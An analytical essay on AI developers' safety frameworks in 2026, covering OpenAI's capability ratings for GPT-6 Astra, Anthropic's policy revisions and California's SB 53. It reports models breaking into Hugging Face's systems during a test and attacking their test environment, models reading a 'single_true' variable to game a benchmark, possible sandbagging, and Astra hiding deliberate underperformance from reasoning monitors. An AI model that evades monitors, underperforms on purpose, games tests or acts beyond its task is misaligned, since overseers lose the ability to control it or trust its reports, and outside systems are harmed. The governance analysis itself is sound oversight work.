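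A bigger gap is between the tests and the threshold they are used to assess. Beating most experts on questions about failed experiments shows that a model has extensive knowledge, but not that a novice could follow its advice at a laboratory bench, which is what the High threshold concerns. OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and said that wet-lab studies might change this conclusion.

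Astra crossed the indicative threshold on three tests, but OpenAI thinks two of them, Tacit Knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated, meaning that they no longer separate better models from worse ones. It is considering retiring both, which would leave only two High tests, with Astra above the threshold on one and below it on the other.

In the card's summary, OpenAI also writes that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, but in the detailed section it writes that it is "treating" Astra as High. "Reaches" suggests a demonstrated capability, but the test results and the remark about wet-lab studies fit "treating" better.

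Astra fell short on all four tests for the Critical threshold, and OpenAI rated it below that threshold. Three of the four tests were new. OpenAI set the thresholds for these three after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but calls them preliminary and expects to change them. It acknowledges that setting them was difficult because no group of human experts had done the tasks to provide a natural comparison. Astra's scores on SHP2 and the cell-entry test were a third or more below the thresholds, so a modest revision would not change those results. Its AAV score was much closer, at 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, but was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529.

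OpenAI also published Astra's scores on two older Critical tests that it was retiring, and they show how a test can fail. On Hard-negative Protein Binding Prediction, the model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, without knowing that there was only one. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a variable name in the testing software that included "single_true". Yet the final Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one protein at random would be right about 20% of the time, so a score of zero can hardly reflect biochemical knowledge alone.

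Astra scored 11.27% on the other retired test, DNA Sequence Design for Transcription Factor Binding, against a threshold of 90%. The test compared the model's designs with another program's predictions and never checked them in a laboratory, so a model could have raised its score by learning to imitate that program's mistakes.

### Self-improvement: from below High to High

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was below High in self-improvement. The clearest published result comes from the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments. Each bug originally took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra's score of 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, was below the indicative threshold for High.

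With so few bugs, a 95% confidence interval around that score runs from about 63% to 88%, and solving one more bug would have added 2.4 points. The test corresponds more closely to its capability threshold than the biology tests do to theirs, because debugging experiments is part of a research engineer's job. But it covers only part of that job, and the High threshold concerns how much a model helps the whole research staff, which also depends on how the staff use it.

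Four other tests covered more of the work: KernelGen 1P (writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware), NanoGPT (training a small language model efficiently), PostTrainBench Lite (improving an existing model) and MLE-Bench Revised (72 machine-learning problems). Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT, but OpenAI cautioned that success with a small model doesn't show an ability to run training at frontier scale.

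Less than eleven weeks later, Astra's successor received a different rating. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, but only GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model at that level it was "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached it earlier.

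Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, gives OpenAI credit for acknowledging the capability instead of avoiding the question. OpenAI also wrote that the model "meets" the threshold, which it did not say in its precautionary findings. A change of rating need not mean a sudden leap in capability, since a model that improves steadily can be below High in one release and reach it in the next.

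### A steady rating in biology

OpenAI's wording on biology changed more than its models' test results did. In July it was "treating" GPT-5.6 as High, and by November it wrote that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High tests and made a small net gain on the Critical ones. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but is not confident, partly because a model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

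Outside testing supports the view that biological ability had changed little. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. The model also improved modestly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but did worse on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and World-Class Biology. SecureBio saw no distinct step up. On ReproBAIT, where an agent must reproduce published biological AI tools, a version without biological safeguards reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task.

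*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) also describes several kinds of evidence that OpenAI tried but that do not yet fit the system of indicative thresholds. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent methods in computational biology, and grades their novelty separately from their accuracy. Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone. OpenAI has no indicative threshold for the Sequitur test yet, so the Safety Advisory Group can weigh the result only by using its judgement.

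The same is true of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. They concluded that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is somewhat reassuring about the Critical threshold, since OpenAI regards creative ideas as one of the bottlenecks. But the experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, whereas the Critical threshold for biology mostly concerns how much the model could help an expert.

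## What a rating requires before release

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must add safeguards before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. In both cases, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's detailed guidelines differ by category.

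| Rating | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before external release | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Security controls |
| Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | The same | The same |

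A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions. The cybersecurity guidelines cover the danger of such a model inside the company because, if it is good at hacking, it might get past the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI needs to control every other risk.

A High rating in self-improvement requires less before release than a High rating in any other category. OpenAI treats it as a milestone by which its investments in safety research and security should be well advanced. When GPT-6.2 Astra received that rating in November 2026, the guidelines required only security controls that the model already needed because of its High rating in biology.

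OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently minimize", so a company could adopt the phrase whether it accepts a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in a thousand or one in a million. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the standard is close to empty, since anyone would want the risk sufficiently minimized at any level of danger.

The rule for Critical models is less strict than it sounds, because the halt ends once OpenAI has specified its standards for Critical safeguards and security. OpenAI doesn't have to publish those standards or get anyone else's approval. It had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. In August 2026 OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)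 reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

On a lenient reading, those new controls were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. A strict reading would place the standard in the framework itself, so all development of Astra should have stopped until the new version of the framework was ready. The wording fits the lenient reading better, which makes the halt much weaker than it first appears.

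### The Safeguards Report

To show that the safeguards for a deployment are good enough, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a score it must reach. The Safeguards Report collects all this, estimates the remaining risk, and notes any weaknesses in the evidence. Many safeguards carry over from one deployment to the next, so most reports should need little new testing.

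The GPT-6 Astra system card includes a public summary of one such report. For cybersecurity, the report covers harm caused by an attacker using Astra and harm caused by Astra acting without permission. The attacker scenarios include a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

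To argue that a model is protected against misuse, OpenAI can show that attackers cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. The framework calls for "one or more" of these arguments for each route to harm.

A company would want several layers of safeguards because a persistent attacker can get past a model's refusals. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. If a separate filter stopped 95% of the answers that got through, that chance would fall to about 8%, but it would reach 99% after a thousand attempts.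 The company therefore also has to monitor use so that it can find and ban persistent attackers early. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it.

The amount of leakage that is tolerable depends on the danger. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many laboratory steps. That argument is harder to make in cybersecurity, where one exploit can work against thousands of machines.

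The framework sets no minimum score for any of these tests. Staff choose the measure and the passing mark for each deployment, and the public summary leaves out details that could help attackers. The critical review of the framework calls most of the suggested safeguards against misuse reasonable but is much more doubtful about those against a misaligned model. OpenAI would count good behaviour in tests as evidence that a model is aligned. Such evidence would not rule out a model that intended harm, because it might behave well during testing and act on that intent only rarely after release.

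### Who makes the decision

The Safety Advisory Group reviews the Safeguards Report together with the Capabilities Report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, then approves or rejects the recommendation. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and controls the budget for carrying out the framework. Leadership can act without the group, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its opinion.

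The board is above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework does not require the board to vote before a release, so a board that wanted to stop one would have to step in on its own initiative, possibly within days.

As another check, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations through an internal procedure. OpenAI promises to investigate these reports and take corrective action if they prove true.

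### If a rival releases an unprotected model

OpenAI can also lower the safeguards it requires for its own models in a category if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability in that category without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information that supports this claim.

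The argument for the clause is that safeguards have drawbacks, and that much of their benefit is lost when a rival's model lacks them. Suppose another company's model will help anyone break into a power company's network. Attackers whom ChatGPT refuses to help can use that model instead. OpenAI's filters then stop few attacks but still hinder the engineers who defend the network. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

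The clause also has some value as a rule about honesty, because a company under competitive pressure might otherwise weaken its safeguards quietly. The critical review supports the clause for this reason and suggests that it could make admitting inadequate protections easier for OpenAI. But the reviewer doesn't trust OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than a competitor might not mean much, even if OpenAI kept it. If the competitor had no safeguards, a single weak filter would be enough to meet it. The real limit is therefore the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

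Risks that look negligible one at a time can also add up. Suppose the unprotected model creates a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and each company that relaxes its own safeguards in response adds half a percentage point. If six companies relax their safeguards, the chance rises to 13%, even though each could plausibly call its own contribution too small to matter.

Open-weight models could make the exception routine, because their developers cannot enforce safeguards after release. If the best open-weight model is no further behind in dangerous abilities than on general benchmarks, then almost every time an OpenAI model crosses a threshold, an equivalent without enforceable safeguards will appear within months.

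A rival's model can affect OpenAI's decisions even without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers factors including the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The framework does not specify how much weight to give that risk. OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because the baseline risk is high and treat that as an ordinary judgement, in which case the duty to announce the change might never apply.

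### Anthropic's move from fixed rules to risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to rely heavily on if-then rules. Under the versions in force from October 2024, a model that reached certain thresholds needed safeguards that met two fixed ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standards, one for security and one for deployment. Another threshold was the ability to automate entry-level AI research. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

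Specific rules make it easier to see when a company falls short. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin in scale that the policy mentioned.

Specific rules also let outsiders see when a company weakens them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders in general, so readers could see which attackers the company no longer promised to stop. OpenAI's security requirements are mostly principles, such as giving staff no more access than they need. They don't specify how capable an attacker the controls should withstand, so outsiders would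 struggle to notice if the company started planning for less capable ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, relies less on fixed triggers. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on its deployed models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals for its safety work.

Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets a roadmap goal, but meeting one may not make a model safer. By April 2026, the company had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

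The policy still contains capability thresholds, and small changes in wording can change them considerably. Version 3.0 described AI that would compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. The two readings can differ considerably because progress also depends on computing power. If research work and computing power contributed equally, doubling the research work alone would speed up progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. A model could then double researchers' productivity but fall well short of doubling the rate of progress.

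Version 3.1 also made it clearer that Anthropic may choose to pause development even when the policy does not require it. Any company can do that, so this is not a commitment, which would have to specify when Anthropic must pause.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, of April 29, 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust now also approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. OpenAI's framework gives no body outside management a comparable say over who reviews the evidence. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, of May 26, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and refined the rules for updating a single model's risk assessment between regular reports.

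Anthropic's report covers all its deployed models, so it can show that their combined risk is unacceptable even when the remaining risk from each one is acceptable. A series of separate ratings could miss this. But a report does not by itself stop anything, and if it estimates a high risk, Anthropic decides how to respond. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold without the matching safeguards was a breach that anyone could identify.

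Google DeepMind has kept more of the if-then form. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and uses test scores as early warnings that a model may be approaching one. Before releasing a model externally that has reached a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has made the risks manageable. Like OpenAI, it decides for itself whether the argument succeeds. The revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its categories.

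### One model, several products

Most customers use a product that combines a model with particular safeguards, rather than the model in the form that a capability rating describes. The company has to decide separately which customers to offer each product to.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same underlying model, so any test of the bare model gives one result for both. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic had outlined this kind of arrangement in October 2024, when it planned to vet partners whose work required looser safeguards, so that the vetting would make up for the protection it removed.

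OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Ordinary users get a version that refuses advanced cyber work, and accounts OpenAI considers risky get one that refuses more. OpenAI planned to allow the advanced work for a small group of testers first, then expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. The cyber scores it published before the release reflect what Astra can do with Daybreak Blue access. They show why OpenAI rated the model Critical but overstate what most customers can get from it.

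A new product can also create new risks even when the model stays the same. In late September 2026, OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra, and described them in an appendix to the model's existing system card. An agent that works for days without supervision has more opportunities to take unauthorised actions than a model in a chat window. OpenAI's framework allows for this by tying each Safeguards Report to a particular deployment.

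Restricting access works only as well as the vetting and the customers' own security. In its threat model, OpenAI notes that vetted customers still create risks, because accounts can be stolen and trusted users can go beyond their approved work. Splitting a model into products doesn't protect its weights from theft, so the company has to guard them at the level the model's most dangerous use requires.

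### Whether the frameworks bind anyone

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI's framework permits far more than it appears to. They use affordance theory, the study of how objects make actions easier or harder, to classify the framework's clauses by whether they allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse actions by OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. People can work around every type of clause except demands and refusals.

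They found that the framework does not demand any risk evaluation. They then compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories, and found that OpenAI prioritised evaluation in only three of them. Within those three, it covered only some of the risks, omitting lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, for example.

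The framework covers three of the 24 categories, which is weak evidence against it. The other 21 include unfair discrimination, false information and environmental harm, which OpenAI never meant the framework to cover. OpenAI describes it as one part of a larger set of safety measures and reserves it for the most severe harms. A company could have a good policy on biological weapons and a separate one on discrimination.

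Coggins and colleagues also find that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to deploy models with medium capabilities for severe harm. They base this on the removal of the "low" and "medium" ratings, and point out that OpenAI had released o1 with medium ratings for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. "Allows" would be fairer, since leaving weaker models unrestricted does not encourage their release. OpenAI had also judged its models of the time too weak to pose severe risks. The finding would be more worrying if OpenAI had set the High threshold too high, but the paper's method cannot test that.

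The third finding, that the chief executive can override every safety recommendation, is the most important. It follows directly from the text, which gives leadership all final decisions. But Coggins and colleagues overstate his control when they describe him as co-leading the board committee that oversees him. Sam Altman helped lead the committee when OpenAI set it up in May 2024 but left it that September. The board's power to reverse him is therefore a more serious check than they suggest, although the board does not have to use it.

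Part of the paper's conclusion applies to any voluntary policy. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is materially just a PDF file. By this reasoning, a stricter document with numerical limits and an automatic halt would not guarantee anything either. A rule is binding only if somebody has the power to enforce it. The paper is more useful as a guide to where OpenAI has kept its freedom of action, such as in appointing the advisory group and keeping the right to bypass it.

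The main reply to such criticism is that companies need discretion while the science is immature. Anthropic concluded from its 2024 review that its policy needed more flexibility. For example, it found that existing techniques could not predict the sixfold margin with confidence. Similarly, OpenAI's first framework banned the release of models that scored above medium after safeguards. Outsiders could easily understand this rule, but it relied on a scoring method that OpenAI later called flawed, so strict enforcement would have held the company to a bad measurement.

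This argument strongly supports letting experts revise tests and interpret odd results, but it gives much weaker support for leaving the final decision to the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. A company could give its reviewers wide discretion over the evidence and still require their consent, or the board's, before releasing a model rated Critical. Anthropic's decision to let its trust approve outside reviewers shows that a company can keep its rules flexible and still give up some control.

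Safety frameworks have also been partly binding by law since January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could do it more harm through lost customers and a damaged reputation.

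OpenAI meets the California requirement with its Frontier Governance Framework, not with the Preparedness Framework. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. The document repeats the definition of Critical cyber capability almost word for word, under the name "Tier 3". But it omits OpenAI's strictest rule, the halt on development, and its most permissive one, the clause about rivals, so both remain voluntary.

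The legal commitment also leaves OpenAI to decide what level of risk is acceptable. A regulator could fairly easily prove that the company skipped the tests it promised to run before deployment, or missed its 30-day deadline for publishing a material change to the framework. It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI released a model whose risks it should have found unacceptable.

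## The part ratings played in the release decisions of 2026

A rating affects a decision if the company acts differently because of it. Outsiders can seldom prove that, but the order of events offers some evidence. A restriction that begins on the day a company announces a rating is probably connected to it, while one that began two weeks earlier had another cause. OpenAI faced three tests of its framework in 2026, all concerning cybersecurity. Anthropic slowed its own work in November.

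### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first release the company treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past cyberattacks that caused severe harm had all required three skills: finding serious flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI tested each skill with one benchmark and set a threshold for each.

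GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level hacking exercises. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, it scored 90% against the predecessor's 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102. It improved much more on Cyber Range, a set of attacks on simulated networks. It completed 12 of the 15 scenarios at least once in 16 tries, while GPT-5.2-Codex had completed eight.

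No earlier model had passed all three thresholds. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High capability, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences and clutter of real ones. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, also found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI therefore wrote that it could not rule out the capability, and applied the High rules as a precaution.

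Those rules call for safeguards against misuse before external release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and sent some risky traffic to a less capable model. Logged-in users got the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, but frequent users of those abilities had to verify their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In 1,375 hours, hired testers found six jailbreaks that each got every request in a sample set past the monitor. OpenAI promised to fix the jailbreaks and decided that they were no reason to delay the release.

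The rules for a High cybersecurity rating also call for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the monitoring ran alongside the work and could not block a harmful action. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, but argued that it didn't need such a report. In a note in the system card, it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

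The note led to a dispute over SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, which had taken effect the month before. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. It leaves most of the framework's content to the company. A developer that promises little can therefore comply easily, and one that finds a promise too strict can openly change it but not ignore it.

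The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had triggered the High rules without putting the misalignment safeguards in place. The group also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, was unconvinced. He wrote that he had read the documents and "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

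The rule OpenAI says it intended makes sense as a policy, because a model that can hack but loses track of its plans after an hour is unlikely to copy itself out of the company or sabotage months of research. But SB 53 holds a developer to the framework it published. There is also some evidence that the stricter reading predates the complaint. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

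OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was weak too. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The same system card also said that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis. None of this proves that the model could carry out a long plan of its own. But OpenAI applied the safeguards when it could not rule out High cyber capability and left them off when it could not properly measure autonomy, even though the uncertainty was similar.

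The dispute has had no clear outcome. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and when Nolan returned to the subject in July, she reported no finding by the state. OpenAI promised to state its meaning explicitly in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. Since May, it has used its separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. A complaint like the Midas Project's would now probably have to rely on that document, which makes it harder to use the law to enforce the stricter promises OpenAI makes elsewhere.

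### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and another was a more capable model that it had not released. Several specialists thought that at least the unreleased model must already have reached Critical, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*

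A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the incident met the threshold on a plain reading, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said if the incident was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

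OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models had been running with reduced safeguards. This does not count against a Critical rating, because OpenAI rates what a model can do without safeguards.

The phrase "of all severity levels" is a better defence. It could mean that flaws of any severity count, or that a model must be able to exploit flaws at every level, including the most serious. Johnston himself pointed out that OpenAI might insist on something like kernel-level access, which gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system. It was unclear whether the exploits used in July gave that level of access. The word "many" is also an obstacle, because breaking into one outside company doesn't show that a model could break into many.

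The specialists' argument is stronger under the other condition, which contains neither phrase. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. They worked out the attack while trying to do well on a test, so they had even less direction than the condition allows. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the strategy was new or the targets well defended, but a successful attack on a real company is more direct evidence of capability than a benchmark score.

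OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was reviewing the incident. On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High. It later described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so neither of the July models had received that rating. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why the incident did not meet the threshold.

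OpenAI says that immediately after the incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of why it paused training for two weeks. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had shown how urgent they were (Fortune, 2026). In September it was more specific and attributed the pause to the incident, writing that it had needed to strengthen its infrastructure. By pausing, OpenAI did part of what a Critical rating requires without giving either model that rating.

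The existing High rating had not led OpenAI to protect the test itself. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI ran retrospective tests and concluded that the break-in would have been prevented by the safeguards it already had on its public products, which it had not used when testing its models' hacking abilities.

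This revived the February dispute, in which OpenAI had argued that it was not required to have misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston replied in July that a model that had worked alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could have answered that the clause covers large-scale internal use, not tests. On that reading, the clause would not cover some of the riskiest runs, those in which testers deliberately reduce a model's safeguards.

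### GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity evidence

On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that played no part in the July incident. It announced this the next day. The company paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

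On September 1, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra met the threshold. Newer models were close to mastering two of the three benchmarks behind the February rating, so OpenAI had retired those two and added harder ones. The table gives the numerical scores that OpenAI and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
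|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in V8, a browser's JavaScript engine, into working exploits | 100% | – |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel into working exploits | 42.4% | – |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code | 99.2% within four attempts | 68.7% within four attempts |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software similar to that used inside OpenAI to contain programs | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

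The perfect score is the least informative of these. The flaws in ExploitBench were already public, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

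Sandbox Bench is closer to the Critical threshold, because all but one of its flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI also ran longer tests on real software, in which its experts could supervise Astra but not give it ideas. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to delegate work to. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

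Johnston had objected, about the July models, that the threshold might require kernel-level access. Astra achieved that access in the laboratory during the operating system test, so the evidence for Critical was stronger in September than in July, even on a demanding interpretation of "all severity levels".

The evidence is weaker on "many" hardened systems. The expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. OpenAI's account of the cyber tests also includes no indicative thresholds like those it published for biology. Astra scored much higher than Sol, but the finding that this improvement amounted to a Critical capability was a judgement. It was reasonable, given that Astra had broken into the current version of a major browser with almost no human help.

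Around this time, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. Whichever account is right, the company gave Astra the stricter rating.

### The conditions of Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the Critical rating. The Safety Advisory Group had made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership had judged the safeguards sufficient.

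The rating greatly affected what customers could do with the model. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests in OpenAI's test of writing exploits that prove a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue access, which OpenAI planned to extend to defenders in phases, it completed 92%. On simulated attacks like those companies commission against themselves, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

OpenAI also began monitoring customers' use of Astra for signs that the model itself was acting without permission. The monitor examines the model's written reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. In tests based on the July incident, with safeguards turned off, Sol tried in 56% of cases to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra did so in none.

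OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weakness in this part of the case for release. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In one experiment, OpenAI told each model to underperform on a test and hide it. A monitor that saw only the written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases with Astra and nearly all of them with Sol. On September 9, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI had a reasonable argument that Astra was less inclined than Sol to misbehave, but it would have had more trouble noticing if that argument was wrong.

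OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had not announced a release date beforehand, so nobody outside the company knows how much earlier Astra would otherwise have come out. It came out 27 days after the August 7 announcement.

### Whether OpenAI honoured the halt

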